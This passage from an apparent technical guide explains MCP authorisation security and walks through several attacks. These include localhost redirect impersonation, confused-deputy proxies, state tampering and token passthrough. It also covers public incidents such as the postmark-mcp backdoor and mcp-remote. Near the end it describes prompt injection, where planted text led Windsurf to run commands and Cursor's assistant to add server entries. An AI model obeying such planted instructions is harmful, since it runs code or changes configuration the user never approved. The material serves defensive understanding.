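  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:8765/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

MCP requires the first three fields. The last one states that the client doesn't authenticate itself when it exchanges the code, because a desktop application has no secret to do it with. The sign-in then goes as follows:

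1. The client reads in the authorisation server's metadata that it supports these documents. It opens the browser with the document's address as `client_id`.
2. The authorisation server signs the user in. Carleton and Parecki recommend doing this before fetching the document, which keeps anonymous visitors from using the server to send requests.
3. The authorisation server recognises the identifier as a web address and fetches the document.
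4. It compares the `client_id` inside the document with the address it fetched. They must match character for character, so an attacker can't pass off a copy of the document on another site as the original.
5. It checks that the document is valid and that `redirect_uris` contains the redirect address in the client's request.
6. It can apply a policy of its own, such as accepting only certain domains.
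7. It shows the consent page.

The authorisation server can be tricked into requesting internal addresses, as clients can during discovery, because a stranger chooses what it fetches. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) forbids the server to follow redirects or contact private and other special-purpose network addresses, and recommends that it read no more than 5 kilobytes. If the document it fetches fails a check, the server must not redirect the browser to the client and should tell the user what went wrong.

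Parecki and Smith wrote this text for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, and it is still a draft. MCP's July 2026 revision refers to the first IETF version, while the newest dates from 2 November 2026. The newest version requires authorisation servers to include `iss`, the value that exposes mix-up attacks, in their responses, but MCP only recommends this.

### What a domain proves

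Only someone who controls `assistant.example.org` can publish a file there, so an attacker can't add their own website to the assistant's redirect addresses. The link attack described above therefore fails if the attacker uses the assistant's identifier.

An impostor can still register another domain and publish a document there with the same name and logo. The document will pass every check before the server's own policy, because the name and logo are the client's own claims. Parecki and Smith therefore recommend that the consent page show the hostname of the client identifier, here `assistant.example.org`. They allow an authorisation server to show only that hostname until someone has reviewed the client. If the server shows a logo, it must serve its own copy so that the client can't change the image after a review.

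An authorisation server can also apply policies based on the domain itself. It might accept only listed domains, warn about recently registered ones, or show an extra warning to the first 100 people who approve a new client. These policies let a server operator restrict access to a few trusted clients without arranging anything with their developers.

If the assistant's maker lets its domain expire, the next owner can publish a new document at the old address and take over the client's identity. The draft allows authorisation servers to respond to a changed document by cancelling earlier approvals or asking for consent again, but does not require them to. A new owner who changes only the redirect addresses might go unnoticed.

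For a web application, the domain can also help show who is running the client. The authorisation code goes to a website listed in the document, and the application can sign its token request with a private key if the matching public key is in the document. The document can't contain a shared secret, because anyone can read it. A desktop application can't rely on either method by itself, because its authorisation code goes to the user's machine and it can't keep a private key secret.

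### Redirects to the user's own machine

The assistant's redirect address, `http://localhost:8765/callback`, identifies the machine that will receive the code, but not the program. Any ordinary program on that machine can listen on port 8765 if the port is free.

Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious program can exploit this. It starts a sign-in using the address of the genuine assistant's document, listens on the port that the assistant normally uses, and receives the code when the user approves. The authorisation server has fetched the correct document and the user has seen the correct name. PKCE does not prevent the attack, because the malicious program created the verifier. The attack works equally well against Dynamic Client Registration, and against manual registration if the program copies the registered identifier.

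The port is a weak obstacle anyway. A desktop application can't be sure that a particular port will be free, so the OAuth rules for redirect addresses on the user's own machine allow the port to vary. Parecki and Smith added this exception to their newest draft.

The attacker first has to get the user to run a malicious program, which takes more effort than sending a link. Such a program could do plenty of damage without OAuth, but a token also lets it reach the user's data on remote servers, and the token may keep working after the user removes the program.

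The Model Context Protocol requires the consent page to clearly display the redirect address's hostname. When a client has only `localhost` addresses, the page SHOULD also show a warning. For the lease example, a good page would name the assistant and its domain, list the permission to read files, and warn that the code will go to a program on this computer whose identity the sign-in service can't confirm. Users then have to decide whether they started the sign-in from the real assistant. Legitimate desktop clients trigger the same warning, so many people will probably learn to click past it.

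The blog proposes a stronger defence, in which the assistant's maker vouches for each sign-in:

1. The maker publishes a public key and runs a service that holds the private one.
2. The user signs in to the maker's service through the assistant.
3. The service issues a short-lived signed statement that the request comes from its client.
4. The authorisation server checks the signature against the public key.

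An impostor would have to break into the maker's service or get through its sign-in. Carleton and Parecki warn that the second is still possible, since a malicious program could pass its requests on to the signing service. Checks by the operating system would be harder to get past. Apple and Google offer them for phone apps, but the blog describes their use in the OAuth sign-in as future work. MCP lets authorisation servers require such evidence, but doesn't oblige them to.

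### Credentials for one authorisation server

Manual registration and Dynamic Client Registration both give the client an identifier, and sometimes a secret, that belongs to one authorisation server. Suppose a web-based assistant has registered with `login.example.net` and stored its secret under the file server's address. Later, the file server's metadata names a different authorisation server, perhaps because the operator changed sign-in companies or an intruder edited the metadata. If the assistant looks up its secret by the file server's address, it sends the secret to the new authorisation server.

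The July 2026 revision requires clients to store these credentials under the issuer of the authorisation server they came from. Clients MUST NOT use them with another authorisation server and MUST register again when the server changes. If a person registered the client by hand, the client can't repeat the registration and SHOULD show an error. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, compares the rule to the advice not to reuse passwords. Client ID Metadata Documents don't need this rule, because their addresses are public and work at any authorisation server that supports the method.

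### Declaring the type of application

Since July 2026, clients that register dynamically MUST also declare an application type. Programs on the user's own device SHOULD use `native`, and applications on a remote website SHOULD use `web`. If the client omits the value, OpenID Connect assumes `web`. Authorisation servers that apply its rules strictly then reject desktop clients that receive codes at `localhost`, because the rules don't allow web applications to do so.

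The code editor Cursor had this problem, according to the user report *Cursor does not send 'application_type': 'native' when registering MCP OAuth clients*. A later report on Cursor's forum found the value still missing in version 3.14.27, after the new rule had appeared.

DeCock shows how an authorisation server can use a client's declared type to check redirect addresses more precisely. The server can require HTTPS for every `web` client and allow a `native` client to use unencrypted HTTP only on the user's own machine. These checks catch mistakes and some unsafe addresses, but they do little against impostors, who can declare whichever type suits them.

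### Keeping or removing Dynamic Client Registration

MCP's November 2025 revision recommended metadata documents (SHOULD) and downgraded Dynamic Client Registration to optional (MAY). The July 2026 revision then deprecated dynamic registration. The main reason to keep it is compatibility with authorisation servers that don't support metadata documents. Without it, users of those servers would have to register each client by hand.

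It also suits clients that have no permanent public web address, such as a program being developed on someone's laptop. Parecki and Smith acknowledge that metadata documents serve these clients less well. They suggest that an authorisation server could host documents for developers, provided it marks those clients clearly and trusts them less.

Some cloud services consist of programs that start on demand and disappear minutes later. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration with Trusted Issuer Credentials* proposes that such programs register with a credential from an issuer the authorisation server trusts. The issuer would then vouch for the client's details. This answers the impersonation objection for those programs, but it isn't a decisive reason to keep dynamic registration, because signed statements can accompany metadata documents too.

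Apart from crowded databases, there are security and maintenance reasons to remove dynamic registration. While an authorisation server accepts dynamic registrations from anyone, an impostor can use them even if every honest client has moved to a metadata document. Metadata documents then protect users only if the consent page makes it obvious which method a client used. Each additional method also gives developers more code to get wrong, as Carleton and Parecki conceded in their own proposal. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for old protocol versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for a deprecation policy.

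AuthZed, which sells permissions software, reports that the security company Obsidian Security tested 660 ordinary authorisation endpoints and found that only 4% supported dynamic registration. If that is typical, most sign-in services outside MCP never offered the method, and keeping it for compatibility mainly helps those that added it for MCP clients.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt Dynamic Client Registration, and existing ones SHOULD migrate away from it. The core maintainers can remove it in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, or keep it longer. They have not yet removed any feature under this policy, but the release announcement by the Model Context Protocol (2026) commits them to removing this one in a future version. Removing it from the protocol won't shut down the registration services already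 running. Each operator has to close its own, and until then anyone can still register there under someone else's name.

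## How does a server use a person's accounts at other services?

Suppose the user asks the assistant to e-mail the lease summary to the landlord. The file server has a `send_mail` tool, which sends messages from the user's account at a separate mail company. The client's token doesn't work there, because `login.example.net` issued it for the file server and the mail company runs its own sign-in service. The file server therefore needs its own token from the mail company.

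Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found that 81 connected to outside services on the user's behalf (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). All 119 accepted dynamic registration, so the share may differ among other servers.

### Two tokens in two places

The file server now has two OAuth roles. It is the resource server for the assistant and a client of the mail company. As a client, it has to register with the mail company and get the user's consent. Engineers call the mail company an upstream service, meaning one that a server depends on.

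| | Token for the file server | Token for the mail account |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | `login.example.net` | The mail company's authorisation server |
| Who stores it | The assistant | The file server |
| What it allows | Calling the file server's tools | Using the mail account, within the scopes the user approved |
| Who can revoke it | The user or an administrator, through `login.example.net` | The user or an administrator, through the mail company |

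A user who removes the file server from the assistant may not realise that the server can still access their mail. The assistant can only delete its own token. The mail token stays in the file server's database until it expires, the operator deletes it or the user revokes it at the mail company. To revoke it, the user has to look for the file server in the mail company's list of connected applications, which will not name the assistant.

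The mail company enforces only the mail token's scopes and can't see which MCP client is behind a request. If the token allows reading and sending, but the user has allowed this assistant only to send, the file server has to enforce the narrower limit. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* warns that a server must determine for itself who may use which tool and not rely on what the client reports.

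### How an attacker can skip the consent screen

Some servers get the upstream token while the user is first signing in to the MCP server. For example, when a client connects to an MCP server for a code host (a service that stores software projects), the server sends the user to the code host's sign-in page, gets a token for the code host, and then issues its own token to the client. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this kind of server an MCP proxy server.

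A proxy of this kind can become a confused deputy, using its authority at the code host for someone the user never approved. According to the guidance, the attack requires all four of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the code host, whichever MCP client is connecting.
- MCP clients can register dynamically with the proxy.
- The code host sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, to remember that the user approved the proxy.
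- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each MCP client before sending them on to the code host.

The user has already connected a legitimate assistant through the proxy, so the cookie is in their browser. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a redirect address on their own website, and sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for that client. The proxy forwards the browser to the code host with the proxy's usual identifier. The code host finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.

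This is correct according to the code host's records, because the user did approve this application and the same application is making the request again. The code host deals only with the proxy and cannot detect that a different client is behind it. It returns an authorisation code to the proxy, which then sends its own authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can act as the user on the code host, although the user only clicked a link and did not approve the attacker's access.

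The proxy's developer can do little about the cookie because it belongs to the code host. The fixed identifier is often unavoidable too, because many services don't offer dynamic registration. MCP has deprecated dynamic registration, and the developer could stop accepting it, but the Model Context Protocol warns that the attack still applies to some proxies. The guidance therefore focuses on the missing approval.

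A proxy MUST keep a record of the clients that each user has approved and check it before contacting the code host. If the client isn't in the record, the proxy MUST first show its own consent page. The page has to name the client, list the permissions it would have at the code host, and show the redirect address. The name is weak evidence of who the client is, but in an attack the redirect address would point to the attacker's website.

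If the proxy stores these approvals in a cookie, the cookie MUST identify the client. A cookie that records only that the user has consented would let the attacker's client through, just as the code host's cookie did. The page also needs protection against forged submissions and against other websites that display it in a hidden frame to trick the user into clicking "approve".

An attacker can bypass even a good consent page if the proxy stores its `state` value too early. When the browser returns from the code host with a `state` value that matches the copy in the user's session, the match is supposed to show that the user approved this sign-in. If the proxy stores that copy as soon as the consent page loads, the values will match whether or not the user approved anything. The proxy MUST therefore store it only after the user approves. It must also accept each value only once and let it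 expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

### Finding the way back to the client

When the browser returns from the code host, the proxy has to send the user back to the right client. Some developers record which client that is in the `state` value, because OAuth returns `state` unchanged at the end of a sign-in. Zhou and colleagues found routing data there in 40 of the 81 servers that connected to outside services.

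`state` is part of a web address that passes through the browser, so anyone who prepares a sign-in link can edit it. One server that the researchers examined, which managed databases, put the client's redirect address in `state` and later sent the authorisation code to whatever address was there. It didn't check that the value was unchanged or that the address was on an approved list. An attacker could put their own address in a link's `state` value, wait for the victim to sign in at the genuine upstream service, and receive the code that gave access to the victim's account. The researchers reported the flaw to the vendor.

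Data like this needs integrity protection, which means the server can detect any change to it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a meaningless random string as `state` and keeping the redirect address in the server's own records. If an attacker changes the string, it no longer matches a record and the sign-in fails. A developer who doesn't want to store records could sign the data instead. The server would still have to compare the signed value with the user's browser session, because a signature proves that the server wrote the value but not whose sign-in it belongs to.

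The two sign-ins can also have different levels of protection. Some servers in the study required PKCE from their MCP clients but did not use it in their own requests to the upstream service. This makes a stolen upstream authorisation code easier to use, even if the client protects its own code well.

### Asking for access in the middle of a call

The file server doesn't need the user's mail account until the assistant first calls `send_mail`, so it can wait until then to ask for access. It asks through elicitation, a request for input from the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the client displays a form and sends the user's answers to the server. In URL mode, which dates from the November 2025 revision, the client only passes on a web address, and the user interacts with the server in the browser.

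Servers MUST NOT use forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Form answers pass through the client, which may log them or include them in the model's context. In URL mode, the client receives the page's address but not what the user types there.

The file server finds that it has no mail token for this user, so it replies to the `send_mail` call with a request for input, which includes the following:

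```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "https://files.example.com/connect/mail?request=7Kd2pQ",
    "message": "Connect your mail account to send this message."
  }
}
```

The process then continues like this:

1. The assistant shows the user the message and the full address, and asks whether to open it.
2. The user agrees. The assistant opens the address in the browser and tells the file server that the user accepted.
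3. The file server's page checks who the user is and redirects them to the mail company.
4. The user signs in there and approves the file server's access.
5. The mail company sends a code to the file server, which exchanges it for a token and stores the token under the user's identity.
6. The file server uses the token to send the message and returns the result to the assistant.

The acceptance in step 2 means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may still close it or refuse the mail company's request. In the November 2025 revision, the server could notify the client when the user had finished. This notification was removed in July 2026, and the client now repeats the original call to get the outcome. With the repeated call, the client sends back a value called `requestState`, which can help the server recognise which request the call belongs to.

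The same method works for services that use API keys instead of OAuth. The user types the key into the file server's page, so the file server receives it but the model never does. An API key may allow the file server to do much more than a token with a few scopes would.

To preserve this separation, the client MUST NOT fetch the address in advance or open it without the user's explicit consent. It also has to open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading it. On an iPhone, for example, an app can use Apple's `SFSafariViewController`, which keeps the page private from the app, but not `WKWebView`, which lets the app read it.

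A hostile server could use URL mode to send people to a fake sign-in page. Clients SHOULD highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those with characters that imitate ordinary letters. The protection still depends on the user noticing that the domain is wrong. Servers MUST NOT put personal information in the addresses they send. They also MUST NOT create links that already grant access, because a malicious client could use such a link to impersonate the user.

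Servers can use URL mode only with clients that declare support for it. The `read_document` call at the start of the lease example declared no optional features, so the file server couldn't have replied with a request like this. It can't use a form to collect a password or key instead. Users of such a client would have to connect their mail account in some other way, perhaps on the file server's website.

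### Making sure the same person finishes

The link in the example and every page it leads to are genuine. An attacker with an ordinary account at the file server can exploit this. The attacker calls `send_mail`, receives a link to connect a mail account, and sends it to another user of the same server instead of opening it. The victim recognises the file server's address, signs in to their own mail and approves access. If the file server doesn't check that the person who approved access is the one who requested the link, it stores the victim's mail token under the attacker's account, and the attacker's assistant can then use the victim's mail.

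Showing the full address doesn't help, because the address is genuine. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to verify that the person who opens the link is the one whose client made the call. The server usually does this by sending the user to its own page before the mail company's, as in step 3.

On that page, the file server reads the browser's session cookie to find out who has signed in. It compares this identity with the `sub` value in the token sent with the call. If the attacker made the call and the victim opened the link, the two differ and the file server stops before involving the mail company. The server can't rely on a name given by the client or the user, since either could give a false one.

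Some MCP servers have no website where users sign in, so they have no cookie to check and have to verify the user in another way. The specification doesn't prescribe a method, but whichever one they choose MUST still work if an attacker changes the address in the link. This check may be the hardest part of URL mode for a small developer, because the connection will work in testing without it.

### Why servers may not forward the client's token

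To get a separate upstream token, the developer has to register with the mail company, build the connection page and store users' tokens safely. Token passthrough avoids this work. The client gets a token for the mail company and sends it to the MCP server, which forwards it with each request. The mail company applies the user's permissions as usual. Passthrough is tempting for a developer who only wants to add an MCP interface to an existing service.

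Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, clients MUST NOT send a server any token that the server's own authorisation server didn't issue, and servers MUST NOT accept or pass on any such token.

One reason is that passthrough defeats the audience check. The mail company should accept only tokens that name it as the audience, so the MCP server would have to accept tokens meant for the mail company. The server then couldn't tell a token the user obtained for this assistant from one a thief took from an unrelated mail application. The thief could use the server to extract the user's data, and might avoid any limits the mail company places on direct requests.

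Passthrough also makes logs misleading. The MCP server may be unable to read a token from another company, and then it can't identify the client calling it. The mail company's logs may show the requests as coming from the client when the MCP server sent them. After a theft, investigators would struggle to work out which program did what.

The damage from a theft can also spread further, as it did from the file server to the employer's archive in the earlier example. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, using separate tokens from the start also makes it easier for a server that begins as a simple relay to add its own security controls if it later needs them.

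A drawback of separate tokens is that a server storing upstream tokens may hold one for every user who has ever connected an account, so a break-in can affect people who haven't used the server for months. A server that only forwards tokens handles just the ones in current use. There are still good reasons for the rule. Separate tokens let the mail company see which application is acting, limit what it does, and cut it off without disturbing the user's other applications.

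### Exchanging a token for another one

Token exchange lets a server get an upstream token without storing one for each user or sending the user through another sign-in. OAuth has had a standard for it, RFC 8693, since 2020. Suppose the file server keeps scanned documents in a separate storage service that also relies on `login.example.net`. When the assistant asks for a scan, the file server first checks the client's token as usual. It then sends a request like this one to the authorisation server (simplified, and without the file server's own credentials):

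```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=(the client's token for the file server)
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource=https://scans.example.com
scope=scans:read
```

The authorisation server decides whether the file server may act for this user at the storage service. If so, it returns a new token, which might contain the following:

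```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.net",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://scans.example.com",
  "scope": "scans:read",
  "act": { "sub": "https://files.example.com/mcp" }
}
```

The `aud` value names the storage service, so that service's audience check works normally. The `sub` value still identifies the user, and `act` identifies the file server as the party acting for them. The storage service can record both, which solves the logging problem. The authorisation server can give the new token fewer permissions or a shorter life than the original. The client's token goes only to the service that issued it, not to the storage service.

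Token exchange depends on trust between organisations, so it suits services that share an authorisation server, or whose authorisation servers' operators have agreed to accept each other's tokens. An independent mail company has no reason to accept a token from `login.example.net`, so the user still has to sign in with the mail company and approve the file server. The Model Context Protocol requires the upstream token to be a separate one issued by the upstream authorisation server, but it doesn't require servers to use token exchange.

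### The Asana exposure of 2025

A server that works for many people has to select the right person's data or token for every request. Research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that servers often reuse one caller's access for another. A server that uses only its own company's data can also fail to keep customers apart, as happened at Asana, a maker of work-planning software.

Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could use their projects and tasks from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have let MCP users see data from other organisations. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, says the bug could have exposed projects, teams, tasks and other items within the MCP user's permissions. The bug appears to have been there for about five weeks, since the release.

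Asana said a fault in its code, not a hack, caused the problem. Its incident report gave no details of the fault, as Lyons reported in The Register on 18 June 2025, so it is unclear which check failed. A spokesperson didn't answer when asked how many customers it affected. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* described the tool as "leaking data for a month", which goes further than Asana's statement that the bug could have exposed data.

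Asana took the server offline when it found the bug, but was slower to explain why. According to the copy of its status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, it described the outage on 5 June as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. That day, it also notified customers who had used the server. Until then, anyone who relied on the status page would have had no reason to check their data.

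The server came back on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to choose to reconnect. It offered customers logs and a list of their users whose data others might have read. Asana now also lets customers on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans allow or block individual MCP clients. These measures can't recover data that has already reached another organisation, so Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

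## What can a server running on the user's own machine reach?

A stdio server runs on the user's own machine, and by default it can open nearly everything the user can. By contrast, Asana's server ran on Asana's computers, so its bug could expose only data customers kept with Asana.

Suppose the user has older leases on a laptop as scanned PDFs and installs a local server to read them. The server relies on an outside text-recognition service, which requires an API key. The entry in the host's configuration file might look like this:

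```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "pdf-reader": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-pdf-server", "/Users/anna/leases"],
      "env": { "OCR_API_KEY": "example-key-4821" }
    }
  }
}
```

`npx` downloads a program from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and runs it. The `-y` confirms the download in advance. The last item in `args` is the folder the server should read. The host passes the key under `env` to the server as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts.

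### What the program can open

Only the server's own code keeps it inside the `leases` folder. The Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers configures a file server with a similar entry, and warns that the server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. An unofficial guide, modelcontextprotocol.info's *Connect to local MCP servers*, calls such a folder list "an implementation agreement, not an operating-system sandbox". A malicious server can ignore the list and read the whole home directory.

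Cantina, a security company, lists what is typically within reach on a developer's machine. Together with the official documentation, its list gives roughly this picture:

| Item | Default access for a stdio server |
|---|---|
| Documents and source code | Whatever the user's account can read or change |
| Login keys for other computers, cloud credentials | Readable if they are in the user's files |
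| Browser sessions, package-manager logins | Often within reach |
| Keys for other MCP servers | Readable if they are in the same configuration file |
| Local databases, services on the internal network | Can connect, though a service may demand a login |
| The host's environment variables | A limited set, plus whatever `env` adds |
| Other people's files, system settings | Only if the user's account has access |

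The limit on environment variables comes from the Model Context Protocol's debugging guide, which says that the exact set depends on the operating system. The limit keeps the host from passing the server a cloud key that the user had set for another program, but it doesn't stop the server from opening a file that contains the same key.

According to the same guide, Claude Desktop writes message exchanges to log files in the user's home directory. A local server running under that user's account can normally open those files too. Even if the host sends each server only what it needs, this separation is weak when a server can read the host's files.

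### Keys in the configuration file

Stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment, not from the OAuth sign-in. The documented way to put them there is the `env` entry, which leaves the key in a plain text file. In a course on building MCP servers, ApX Machine Learning warns that Claude Desktop's configuration file contains plaintext credentials and advises making it readable only by the user's own account.

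That advice protects the keys from other people who use the computer, but not from other MCP servers, which run under the same account. If the user has five local servers with a key each, the least trustworthy one can read all five keys. A plain file can also end up in a backup or, if it is part of a software project, in the copy the developer shares with colleagues. TechTarget's *MCP security risks and mitigation strategies* lists credential exposure among its top five MCP risks, based on editorial judgement rather than a count of leaked keys.

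Instead of leaving the key in the file, the host could store it in a keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords, and fetch it when it starts the server. Backups and shared folders would then no longer contain a readable copy. How well a keychain protects the key from other programs on the machine depends on the operating system. macOS can restrict an item to particular applications, while on Windows and many Linux desktops a program running as the same user can generally retrieve it. A keychain doesn't protect the key if the server it is meant for is malicious, because that server must receive the key to call the text-recognition service.

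A stolen short-lived token would soon expire, whereas a stolen API key typically works until someone revokes it. A local server can get short-lived tokens by signing in to the outside service as an OAuth client, but it then has to store a refresh token or some other lasting credential. A malicious server that keeps running can go on getting new tokens.

Narrow permissions help in both cases. A key that can only submit pages for text recognition lets a thief run text recognition at the user's expense, while a key for the whole cloud account may give them access to the company's databases.

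### What the user approves at installation

Many hosts offer one-click installation, where a link or button on a web page adds an entry like the one above. If the host starts the program without asking, anyone who can get the user to click can run a command on the user's machine. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a mandatory consent dialog. VS Code and Cursor already had one, but the specification did not require other clients to add one.

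The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now contains the requirement. Before a client connects a new local server through one-click configuration, it MUST:

- show the exact command it will run, with all arguments and without cutting anything off;
- identify this clearly as a potentially dangerous operation that runs code on the user's system;
- get the user's explicit approval;
- let the user cancel.

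The ban on shortening matters because an attacker could otherwise put the harmful part of a long command beyond the edge of the dialog.

All limits on the server after it starts are only recommended. Clients SHOULD run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant more, such as access to a particular folder. They SHOULD also highlight suspicious parts of the command, such as a request for administrator rights or a mass deletion, and warn when the command touches login keys or system directories. A client can therefore meet every requirement and still start the server with all the user's privileges.

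The dialog works best against an attacker who hides something in the command itself, and is much weaker against a malicious package. The command `npx -y example-pdf-server` looks the same whether or not the package is malicious, because any harmful code would be in the download. A careful user could look up the package and its publisher, but most people who want to read a PDF probably won't.

The requirement also covers only one-click installation. It doesn't require a dialog when someone copies an entry from a web page into the configuration file by hand, although the result is identical. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, that skilled attackers can make a command look legitimate, and that some clients will implement the dialog badly.

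### Three public cases

Three well-documented cases from 2025 each put a user's machine or data at risk by a different route. The versions and severity ratings below come from advisories by GitLab, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025). (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

| | mcp-remote | MCP Inspector | postmark-mcp |
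|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-6514 | CVE-2025-49596 | No CVE |
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Below 0.14.1 | 1.0.16 and later |
| Severity | 9.6 out of 10 | 9.4 out of 10 | Critical |
| Remedy | Update to 0.1.16 | Update to 0.14.1 | Remove the package |
| Where the fault lay | Client software | A developer tool's local proxy | Package supply |

The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them means little.

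#### mcp-remote

mcp-remote is a small program that lets a host which supports only local servers use remote ones. The host starts it over stdio, and it passes messages on to the remote server. Users who thought of themselves as connecting to a service on the internet were therefore also running a local program, with their own privileges.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that mcp-remote didn't check that the sign-in address in a remote server's metadata was an ordinary web address. On Windows, the library it used to open addresses passed them to PowerShell, a program that runs commands, so a malicious server could supply an address that PowerShell would partly treat as a command. The attack worked during connection, before the user had seen a sign-in page or approved any tool calls.

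JFrog demonstrated full control over the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start existing programs but had only limited control over what they did. If the user connected over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker on the same local network could alter the server's reply without owning the server.

The fault was in how the client handled an address it had no reason to trust. Under the official security guidance, clients MUST accept only web addresses for sign-in and MUST NOT use a command shell to open them.

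#### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is the project's own tool for testing servers. Its web interface runs in the developer's browser and sends requests to a proxy on the same machine, which then starts servers over stdio. Tenable, one of the companies that found the flaw, said the tool was downloaded over 38,000 times a week.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the proxy accepted unauthenticated requests to launch commands, so anyone who could send it a request could run a program with the developer's privileges. Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* reports that Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and a second, independent one from Oligo Security on 18 April. The CVE entry appeared on 13 June.

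The fault lay in the Inspector, which had put a network service in front of stdio without requiring a login, and not in the message format or the stdio transport. But a login alone doesn't make this arrangement safe. The official guidance warns that hostile code running inside the web interface can take the interface's token and send legitimate-looking commands to the proxy. It recommends that such proxies sandbox the servers they start and ask for additional authorisation before running dangerous commands.

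#### postmark-mcp

The `postmark-mcp` server was itself hostile. Postmark, an e-mail delivery service, had its own MCP server but had not published it on npm. Someone else published it there as `postmark-mcp`. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the publisher copied Postmark's code from GitHub and later added one line that sent them a blind copy of every e-mail. Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor in version 1.0.16.

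Koi Security, which discovered this in September 2025, points out that the assistant could not have noticed. It called a tool to send an e-mail, and the tool reported success. A user who read and approved every call would have missed it too, because the server added the extra recipient after the call arrived.

A sandbox would probably have made little difference, because the server had a legitimate reason to contact Postmark and a valid key. It could send the stolen copies through the same e-mail service as the originals. Postmark advised users to check their e-mail logs and to consider replacing any credentials they had sent by e-mail while the backdoor was active.

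Koi put the number of compromised installations at 1,500 a week. That is almost certainly too high, since the secure e-mail vendor Paubox counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package left npm. The Stack reported that the package disappeared after Koi contacted its developer. This did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

### Is running commands a design flaw?

In April 2026, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, argued that the problem with stdio was in MCP itself, calling it a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the official SDKs. The SDK runs whatever command a developer gives it, without checking that the command starts an MCP server.

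OX found this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool that let users set up their own stdio server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers entered a command unrelated to MCP. The tool returned an error because no server had started, but the command had already run on the computer hosting the tool.

The researchers found similar weaknesses in other products. They ran commands on six live commercial platforms and sent developers more than 30 reports. Their list of CVEs has ten entries, though two products share a number. Three entries were marked as patched when OX published. In some of these products, an outsider could enter a command through a web page without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, instructions planted in material the model read could cause a command to run without any action by the user.

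Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It told OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user can approve or refuse the change to the configuration file. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. It reports that the main argument was for flexibility, because a universal standard should not restrict what developers can run.

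The project's written position is more careful than Anthropic's reply. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious stdio server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the transport is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to isolate it themselves. Cantina quotes notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026 that read "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

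The maintainers' answer describes the transport correctly. The stdio transport is meant to start a program that somebody has chosen, and every major programming language has a function that does the same. If a website passes a visitor's text to such a function, security engineers blame the website. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO made a similar comparison, saying that stdio is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm.

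Anthropic's argument from permission applies much more narrowly. It fits a desktop editor that shows the user a change and waits for an answer, but Windsurf didn't wait. On a hosted platform, a stranger may enter the command, and the owner of the machine is never asked. The comparison with npm also fails there, because people who install a package are at least choosing to run it on their own computer.

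What OX shows, then, is that many developers passed untrusted input to a function that runs commands. Three of the products on its list were patched while the protocol stayed as it was, so the flaws could be fixed one product at a time. Cursor did this in a related case described by Cantina, in which planted text could get the assistant to add a new server entry to the configuration. The remedy was to stop the assistant from writing to such files without approval. (What happens when an entry changes after the user has approved it is a separate problem.)

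But when so many teams make the same mistake, the SDK's design deserves some of the blame. OX proposes either a list of allowed commands or a rule that the SDK runs only servers declared in a manifest. OX's own results weaken the case for the list. Upsonic, one of the products it tested, already had one, and OX got around it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`. If a list allows `npx`, any package on npm can run.

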